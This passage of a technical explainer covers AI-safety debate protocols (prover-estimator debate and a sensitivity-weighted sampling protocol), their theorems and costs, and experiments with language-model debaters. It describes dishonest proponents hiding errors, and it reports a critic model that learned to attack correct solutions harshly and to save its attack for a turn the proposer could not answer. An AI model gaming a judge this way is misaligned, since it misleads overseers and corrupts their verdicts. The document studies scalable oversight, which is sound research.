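After three splits, the last stake is 80⁴, or about 41 million, times the first payment. In the July 2026 revision, which corrected the definition of stability, the stakes grow by a factor of F instead. With F = 4, the last stake is 256 times the first payment.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let V be the proponent's total payoff and s the first payment, which is r^(d+1) for a debate with d splits. The main theorem has one part for honest proponents and one for all proponents.

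In the corrected version, an honest proponent has a strategy that gives it an average payoff of

E[V] ≥ s

on most questions, whatever the challenger does and however much it computes. The average here is over the random draws. This part assumes that the proponent knows the correct answers to its subclaims and that its argument is stable. If each assumption holds for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions, the result holds for at least 1 − 2γ. In the 2025 version, the bound was (1 − ε)s.

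The second part covers every proponent, honest or not. For each one, some challenger of limited size keeps the payoff, averaged over questions, to

E[V] ≤ s × P(the proponent's answer is right) + η.

Here η is a margin that the challenger can reduce by computing more. A proponent who is always wrong therefore earns at most η. This bound holds even if stability fails and nobody can answer the subclaims, so obfuscated arguments don't help a dishonest proponent on average.

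A second theorem combines the two parts. Suppose a trained proponent answers a share g of the questions wrongly, and its challenger plays almost as well as possible against it. The proponent then earns at most about (1 − g)s + η, although by answering honestly it could have earned at least (1 − 2ε)s. The 2ε allows for questions on which it lacks the knowledge or a stable argument. If neither debater can gain more than α by switching strategy, then

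g ≤ 2ε + η/s + 2α/s.

If η = εs and α < εs, then g < 5ε, so the proponent is right on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions. The 2025 version gave a bound of 1 − 4ε.

This guarantee is weak for the values of ε used above. In the 2025 version, ε = 0.1 guarantees only that more than 60% of yes-or-no answers are right. A 95% guarantee would need ε = 0.0125, and the stakes would then have to grow 640-fold each round. In the corrected version, ε no longer affects the stakes. A 95% guarantee there needs ε = 0.01, and the challenger needs more computation to achieve it because η must shrink to a hundredth of the first payment.

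An honest proponent with a fragile argument can earn much less than s. Suppose its claim needs 100 subclaims, all of which are true, but the stakes assume that F is 4. With one split, the first reward is 1/16. A dishonest challenger can give the claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 1% chance of being false, with no two false together. These figures are consistent, so the proponent misses the first reward, gains nothing from the split and gets only 0.01 from the judge, for a total of 0.01 instead of 0.0625. If one subclaim had been false and nobody could tell which, the proponent would have averaged zero. The honest argument still earns more, but the difference may be too small to train on.

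According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers could tell whether training had worked from the proponent's average payoff, since a dishonest proponent can't match an honest one's. But this requires a well-trained challenger, because a proponent facing a weak one could get just as high a payoff by exploiting its bad probabilities as by telling the truth.

### Figures the proponent can't tell from the truth

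The second part of the theorem depends on the challenger giving figures that the proponent can't distinguish from the truth. Computer scientists call this *outcome indistinguishability*. Let x be a question together with the proponent's subclaims, and h(x) the challenger's probabilities for every combination of answers to them. The challenger's figures are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if

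|E[f(x, correct answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))]| < δ

for every test f that the proponent could cheaply carry out. Each test gives a result between −1 and 1, and the averages are over all the questions.

In the example of the code changes, one such test checks whether the date-handling subclaim is false. It returns yes 40% of the time on the correct answers, but only 10% of the time on answers drawn from the challenger's first probabilities. The proponent gained the same difference, 0.3, on average by exploiting those probabilities. The rewards in the debate are also tests of this kind, so if no test can detect a difference of δ, the proponent can gain less than 2δ in each round on average.

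The proof builds such a challenger using *online gradient descent*. The method starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. It then looks for a test that detects a difference of at least δ, and shifts the probabilities slightly to reduce that difference. In the code example, this means giving more probability to combinations in which the date-handling subclaim is false. After each shift, it adjusts the numbers so that they are valid probabilities again. It repeats these steps until no test can detect a difference of at least δ.

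A standard result about online gradient descent limits how many steps this can take, because the average error it corrects must fall as the number of steps grows. The limit is on the order of 2^q/δ² steps, or about ten million for ten subclaims and δ = 0.01. The finished challenger consists of all these corrections, applied in order. The tests use only the proponent's own strategy, so the challenger doesn't need any ability that the proponent lacks, though it does need to use that strategy many times.

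Nobody can run this procedure on a hard question, because every step compares the challenger's probabilities with the correct answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a suitable challenger of limited size exists, but training would have to find it another way. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Jacob Pfau suggested this as a possible reason to think the result is too weak to matter in practice. The worry is reasonable, since there are many small programs that no known training method finds.

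### Guarantees on average and against a fixed proponent

The tests average over all questions, so the challenger can be badly wrong about a small group of them. Suppose δ = 0.01 and questions about a rare disease make up 0.4% of all questions. The challenger's probabilities could be completely wrong for those questions, and the two averages would still differ by at most 0.008. That is less than δ, so the tests would miss the error. The payoff in a single debate is also only loosely related to who was right. This may be good enough for training, which uses many debates, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is correct.

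Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that no protocol could avoid this weakness. Li and colleagues have since proved a guarantee that holds for each individual question, using different rules for the same kind of argument.

The second theorem also relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the strategy that will do best once a follower has seen it and chosen the best reply. Here the proponent leads and the challenger follows. The order matters because the proof builds the challenger by consulting a fixed proponent, and it doesn't give a single challenger that works against every proponent.

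Suppose the challenger has learned that bugs are often in date handling. If the proponent starts hiding them in currency conversion, the challenger's probabilities will be wrong again until it learns the new pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the challenger several times for each update to the proponent, so that the proponent always trains against something close to the challenger's best reply. Li and colleagues say this condition is technically much weaker than a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the opponent does, and is less stable to train for.

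### The challenger's costs

The size of the challenger in the 2025 theorem is

O(q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits. In the corrected version, the factor 2^(2q) becomes 2^(3q). Both are constant in theory, because q doesn't grow with n.

| Subclaims per split | 2^(2q), 2025 version | 2^(3q), corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,000 | about 33,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
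| 20 | about 1 trillion | about 10^18 |
| 60 | about 10^36 | about 10^54 |

The last row is a problem for the arguments that suit the protocol best, such as the earlier drug claim, which splits into 60 parts at each of three levels. Because the claim's F is low, training would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful signal, compared with 60³ = 216,000 if the challenger picked subclaims at random. But the bound on the challenger's size includes a factor of about 10^54.

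The 2025 theorem compares the protocol with writing out the whole argument, which takes n^c steps for some power c. η must be smaller than the first payment to be useful, and that payment was 1/n in that version. The term n/η² is then at least n³, so the protocol saves work only if c is above 3. For c = 4 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's width is on the order of 4 × 80⁴, or about 160 million subclaims per split. Even then, the protocol saves work only on questions far longer than any practical one.

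These numbers are upper limits from one method of proof, and a trained model might need far less. A language model doesn't have to store a table of every combination of answers. Under the 2025 rules it states only q probabilities per round, because the random draw settles the earlier answers before it gives each new one. The corrected rules use each subclaim's marginal probability, which has to be calculated from all the combinations or estimated by sampling. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model's probabilities are good enough without the full table.

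### Training language models to debate

Most of the evidence on training with debate comes from models that argue in words. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that a judge became more accurate as the debaters trained to win, even though the training used no correct answers. The researchers found no such improvement with *consultancy*, in which one model tries to convince the judge without an opponent. This is evidence that an opponent helps, but it is little evidence about prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger gives probabilities instead of arguing. In more recent experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic also argued in words, against a whole solution.

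A critic that argues in words can learn to persuade the judge with false criticism. In training runs from 2026 on competition mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B both proposed and criticised solutions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The proposer became more accurate, and did better than when it trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were right. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. These runs are only suggestive because they used one random seed and one set of problems, and they didn't test probabilities for subclaims.

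This tactic should fail under the prover-estimator rules. If the challenger gave low probabilities to true subclaims, the proponent could pick one, say that its probability was too low, and be rewarded when the judge agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities from a language model either by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities it assigns internally to the words "yes" and "no".

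Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol directly on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The proponent defended one answer and split it into subclaims, the challenger gave each subclaim a probability, and the proponent chose which to pursue. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and stronger commercial models judged the leaves. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the challenger to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. They updated the proponent once for every five challenger updates, to match the theory's leader-and-follower structure.

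Neither debater clearly learned. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration rose and fell without lasting improvement. The proponent hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the challenger's probabilities were near 50% at every level, although it could see the passage.

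Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the protocol, but they also describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't support that second conclusion. If the subclaims are unrelated to the claim, the judge's answers about them carry almost no information about whether the claim is true, so the debaters have little to learn from. Stronger models might avoid unrelated subclaims, and Guan and Hou list small models and limited computing power among their study's weaknesses. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 iterations took four days.

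The experiment also departed from the theory in two important ways. First, the theorem assumes stable arguments, which Guan and Hou tried to achieve by checking each leaf several times and taking the majority answer. This makes the judge's answers steadier, but it doesn't stop small errors in the subclaims from changing the conclusion. Second, they trained the challenger to be accurate on each subclaim, whereas the protocol bases its reward on the proponent's gains, including gains from inconsistent figures. As the lottery showed, figures can each be accurate and still imply the wrong conclusion.

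Guan and Hou also didn't test the problem the protocol was designed for. Their debates were shallow, they built no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they didn't measure obfuscation. They recommend starting with leaves that a program can check, then training the challenger on a fixed set of coherent subclaims until it is well calibrated, and then training the two debaters together. Tests with deep trees and hidden flaws would come last.

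## Sampling subclaims by their effect on the conclusion

A challenger can catch a false claim without knowing which subclaims are weak, as long as the argument isn't fragile. Li and colleagues proved this in October 2026 with a protocol that requires less of the challenger than prover-estimator debate does, because the challenger doesn't have to estimate how likely any subclaim is to be true. The challenger uses only the aggregation rule and the proponent's answers to work out how easily errors in those answers could overturn the conclusion. If errors could overturn it too easily, the proponent loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on how much the conclusion depends on each one.

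### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on the aggregation rule, the depth d and a limit on the sensitivity number F. The proponent then answers the question yes or no. Each round has three steps:

1. The proponent splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one yes or no. It loses at once if these answers don't yield the answer it is defending.
2. The challenger calculates F for these answers. If F is above the limit, the proponent loses at once.
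3. The challenger draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds, the judge answers the subclaim that is left, and the proponent wins if it gave the same answer.

An honest challenger never has to decide whether an answer is right, so a short program could be the challenger. Obfuscation gives the proponent no extra advantage over such a program, because the program doesn't search for the flaw.

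### Calculating F

A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing the proponent's answers to all of them, and to no others, changes the answer to the claim. F measures how thinly someone could spread errors over the subclaims and still overturn the conclusion. To calculate it, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and make the total weight as large as possible without letting the blocks that contain any one subclaim add up to more than 1:

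F = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Dividing the block weights by F turns them into probabilities. Someone who picks a block with these probabilities and makes every answer in it wrong will always overturn the conclusion, but each answer will be wrong at most one time in F. If F is high, errors can therefore reverse the conclusion even though a judge who checks any single answer will rarely find it wrong.

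Each linear program has a partner called its *dual*. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each subclaim instead of each block, and makes the total as small as possible:

F = min (t₁ + … + t_q), where tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing the blocks and hitting them, and notes that their best totals are equal. It is easy to see that the block weights can never add up to more than the subclaim weights:

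Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ = Σ_i tᵢ Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ Σ_i tᵢ.

So if block weights and subclaim weights have the same total, that total must be F. The challenger then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/F.

Complexity theorists studied these weights before Li and colleagues applied them to debate. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) credits them to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. It adds that the weights match, up to constant factors, the "randomized certificates" that Aaronson had introduced for checking a result by reading a few positions at random.

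### Worked cases

Suppose the conclusion requires all n subclaims to hold, and the proponent says yes to each. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so the blocks can have a total weight of n. Giving each subclaim a weight of 1 also satisfies the dual, and these weights also total n. So F = n, and the challenger picks each subclaim with probability 1/n.

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 papers support it, and the proponent says that 40 do. At least ten of those 40 answers must be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Divide the 40 papers into four groups of ten, and give each group a weight of 1, for a total of 4. In the dual, give each of the 40 papers a weight of 1/10 and the other 20 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least ten of the 40 papers, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight is again 4, so F = 4, and the challenger picks one of the 40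 papers uniformly at random.

In the earlier example of 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so F = 50 and the proponent loses immediately under a limit of 4.

F depends on the answers as well as the rule. To defend the claim that a lorry may cross four bridges, the proponent has to say yes to all four, so F is 4. If it defends the opposite claim instead, it only has to name one bridge that is too weak. That bridge is then the only sensitive block, so F is 1 and the challenger always picks that bridge.

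The weights can also be unequal. In the earlier argument about a migraine pill, the conclusion needs premise P and at least three of five studies. If the proponent says yes to all six, the dual weights are the same as Adams's degrees of essentialness, 1 for P and 1/3 for each study, so F is 8/3. The challenger picks P with probability 3/8 and each study with probability 1/8. If the conclusion is false, the proponent must be wrong about P or about at least three studies, and either way the challenger has at least a 3/8 chance of picking a wrong answer. A challenger that always attacked P, as the importance measures suggested when the subclaims were independent, would never catch a proponent that hid its errors in the studies.

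Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a simpler measure for a protocol with one AI system and no opponent. They call a computation robust if a small fraction of wrong human answers can't change its output. A person can then spot-check a few of the answers. Li and colleagues note that this corresponds to giving all the subclaims equal weight. For the 60 papers, equal weights of 1/10 add up to 6, so a random check has at least a 1/6 chance of finding a wrong answer. Ignoring the 20 papers that the proponent doesn't rely on raises this to 1/4. Over three levels, the chances are 1 in 216 and 1 in 64.

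### How often the challenger catches a false claim

Suppose the proponent is wrong about the claim but its answers pass both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that it has answered wrongly. Changing those answers, and no others, would make every answer correct. Correct answers to the subclaims always yield the correct answer to the claim, so the conclusion would change too. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights add up to F,

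P(the challenger picks a subclaim in B) = Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ/F ≥ 1/F.

In the next round, the proponent again defends a wrong answer, so the same reasoning applies. If F is no higher than this at any of the d splits, then with probability at least F^(−d) the proponent reaches the judge with a wrong answer or loses earlier. The earlier proof for deductive arguments showed only that B contains at least one subclaim, while this one also gives the probability that a randomly picked subclaim is in B.

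With F = 4 and d = 3, a proponent of a false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. An honest proponent who meets the theorem's conditions never loses, so a single loss justifies rejecting the claim. The chance of at least one loss in r debates is at least 1 − (63/64)^r, which reaches 95% at r = 191. The judge then decides 191 leaves in a tree with 216,000 leaves.

The next table shows how the cost depends on the size of the majority, assuming the same majority at each of three levels.

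| Papers in favor | F | Chance of catching a false claim | Debates for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 45 of 60 | 3 | 1 in 27 | 80 |
| 40 of 60 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |

The protocol saves no work on an argument that needs all its parts, because F^d then equals the number of leaves. With 1,000 leaves, 95% detection takes about 3,000 debates, while checking every leaf would take 1,000 judgments and find the flaw for certain. Splitting each claim into fewer parts lowers F but adds levels, so designers have to choose the limit on F and the depth together.

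### A lower bound for any protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same terms. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest challenger. The checker can see the whole tree, question the proponent freely and choose each leaf after learning the answers to earlier ones. But it has to treat human judgment as a *black box*, which means it can learn a leaf's correct answer only by asking.

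Suppose a claim rests on 40 of 60 papers, each paper on 40 of 60 findings, and each finding on 40 of 60 facts. We can make the claim false by picking at random ten of the 40 papers, ten of the 40 findings under each of those papers, and ten of the 40 facts under each of those findings, then reversing the answers to these facts. This changes 1,000 of the 64,000 supporting facts, so each supporting fact has a 1 in 64 chance of being changed. A checker that asks about m facts has at most an m/64 chance of asking about a changed one. If it misses them all, it gets the same answers as if the claim were true, so it gives the same verdict.

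For any checker that asks m questions, the chance of accepting the sound argument exceeds the chance of accepting some false version of it by at most m/F^d. With F^d = 64, a checker would need at least 0.95 × 64, or about 61, questions to accept every sound argument and reject 95% of false ones. The sampling protocol uses 191, about three times as many.

Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance optimal* because their lower bound applies to each argument separately. For a given level of reliability, no black-box method can improve on the sampling protocol by more than a constant factor, whether the argument is a unanimous vote or a narrow one. An ordinary lower bound shows only that some arguments are hard to check, so another method might still be much faster on easier ones.

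The bound assumes that all the leaves ask different questions, since one answer could otherwise settle many leaves. The theorem also measures only how hard it is to check what one particular tree implies, although Li and colleagues summarise it as a statement about the best decomposition of a claim. It doesn't rule out a shorter way to reach the same conclusion, such as a primality test instead of a search through ranges of possible factors.

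The black-box assumption is a stronger restriction. A challenger that has found errors in ten papers from one laboratory has reason to doubt an eleventh, but the bound assumes it can't make such inferences. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using what the challenger knows. They also note that some classical protocols are much more powerful because the verifier can examine the computation behind the answers. They find this approach implausible for human judgment, because the verifier would have to read the code that produces the judgment.

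Chen and colleagues show that their verifier needs to ask only one question if the source of the answers is known to be a low-degree polynomial, so that some answers constrain others. They see this as a first step towards handling sources that a simple machine-learning model could learn. It is unknown whether human judgment has enough structure of this kind.

### Compared with prover-estimator debate

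The corrected 2025 protocol also works best on arguments with a low F. But its guarantee against dishonest proponents holds only on average over many questions, whereas the sampling protocol's holds for each false claim.

The challenger also doesn't have to keep relearning where a proponent hides its errors. The weights depend only on the rule and the proponent's answers, so moving an error doesn't help the proponent.

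Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that an honest proponent of a true claim always wins and an honest challenger almost certainly catches a false claim if the debate is repeated often enough. Random sampling isn't always the challenger's best reply in a single debate. If a proponent always put its errors in the same ten papers, a challenger that knew this could pick one of them every time instead of one time in four. A dishonest proponent can also win up to 63 of 64 debates, so training has to respond to a difference of less than two percentage points between the win rates of honest and dishonest proponents.

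The challenger's calculation is also much simpler than in prover-estimator debate, where the bound on the challenger's size has a factor of 2^(3q). The linear program can still have up to 2^q − 1 blocks, which is about 10^18 for an irregular rule with 60 subclaims. But for a majority vote, F is the number of answers in favor divided by the number that would have to be wrong, such as 40/10. Li and colleagues prove their results mathematically and don't test the protocol on language models.

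### When answers are only probably right

The protocol deals with one part of the problem of uncertain subclaims by measuring whether errors too rare to notice could overturn the conclusion, and rejecting arguments where they could. But the theorem doesn't allow the honest side to make any errors. It assumes that every subclaim has a definite answer, that an honest proponent knows the answer at every node it might have to defend, and that correct answers to the parts guarantee the correct answer to the whole.

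The conclusion itself could be a probability. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a paper on quantum complexity, defines F for rules whose output can be any number from 0 to 1. The weights of the subclaims in a block must then add up to at least the change the block causes. Suppose a rule takes the share of 60 trials that found an effect as the probability that a drug works. Each trial gets a weight of 1/60, and F is 1. If the proponent's answers make this probability 25 percentage points too high, at least a quarter of them are wrong, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. But the answer about each trial still has to be yes or no.

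The theorem also treats the judge's answer to a leaf as correct, so it does not account for judge error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues.

### How many mistakes the protocol can tolerate

Li and colleagues' bound allows a rough estimate of the effect of judge errors, which they don't calculate. If the judge wrongly rejects a fraction e of the leaves that an honest proponent has answered correctly, the honest proponent loses a fraction e of its debates. A dishonest proponent loses about F^(−d) of its debates if it spreads its errors as thinly as F allows and leads the debate to questions that judges find easy. So loss rates are guaranteed to distinguish the two only if e is below roughly F^(−d), which is 1/64, or about 1.6%, for F = 4 and d = 3. The true limit is slightly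 lower, since judges will also accept some false leaves.

Even below this limit, a single loss no longer shows that the claim is false. If e is 0.5%, an honest proponent has a 62% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The judge would have to count losses over a longer series. In 1,000 debates, an honest proponent would lose about five and a dishonest one about 16. If the judge's errors are independent, rejecting every claim with ten or more losses would mean wrongly rejecting about 3% of honest proponents' claims and accepting about 5% of dishonest proponents' claims.

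Above the limit, honest and dishonest proponents might still be distinguishable if the judge made errors at the same rate in both kinds of debate. With a 5% error rate on true and false leaves alike, the honest proponent would lose 5% of debates and the dishonest one about 6.4%. Detecting this difference would take about 2,900 debates and precise knowledge of the judge's error rate. The dishonest proponent could also eliminate the difference by avoiding difficult leaves.

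Chen and colleagues suggest reducing human error by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods reduce only random errors, which *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats separately from systematic ones.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the best method of combining human judges, a weighted vote, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The remaining error rate of almost 35% is over 20 times the limit of 1.6%. But those judges were deciding whole debates about unfamiliar science and technology, and looking up a version number should be much easier. The leaves of a recursive debate would need to be closer to the version lookup.

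An honest proponent's mistakes count towards the same limit. If it is right about 99% of the leaves it has to defend, it will lose one debate in 100 even with a perfect judge. If it is wrong about a larger subclaim, its honest answers one level down may contradict what it said earlier, and it then loses immediately.

Uncertain inferences have a similar effect. Suppose 0.5% of true claims don't have a majority of the evidence in their favor. If the top claim is one of them, the proponent can't defend it honestly, however many debates there are. Otherwise, an honest proponent still loses about 1% of its debates because of the other two splits, which is most of the 1.6%.

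A few such exceptions wouldn't change the vote, since ten of the 40 papers would have to be wrong to overturn it. But the debate follows only one paper, and the honest proponent loses if it can't defend its answer about that one. It could avoid some of these losses by predicting what the rule will decide about each paper instead of saying what it believes, but the debate would then reward those predictions instead of honesty.

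These limits restrict how deep a debate can go. If these sources together make an honest proponent lose 1% of its debates, the tree can have at most three levels at F = 4, or six at F = 2. With a loss rate of 0.1%, it can have four levels at F = 4, or nine at F = 2.
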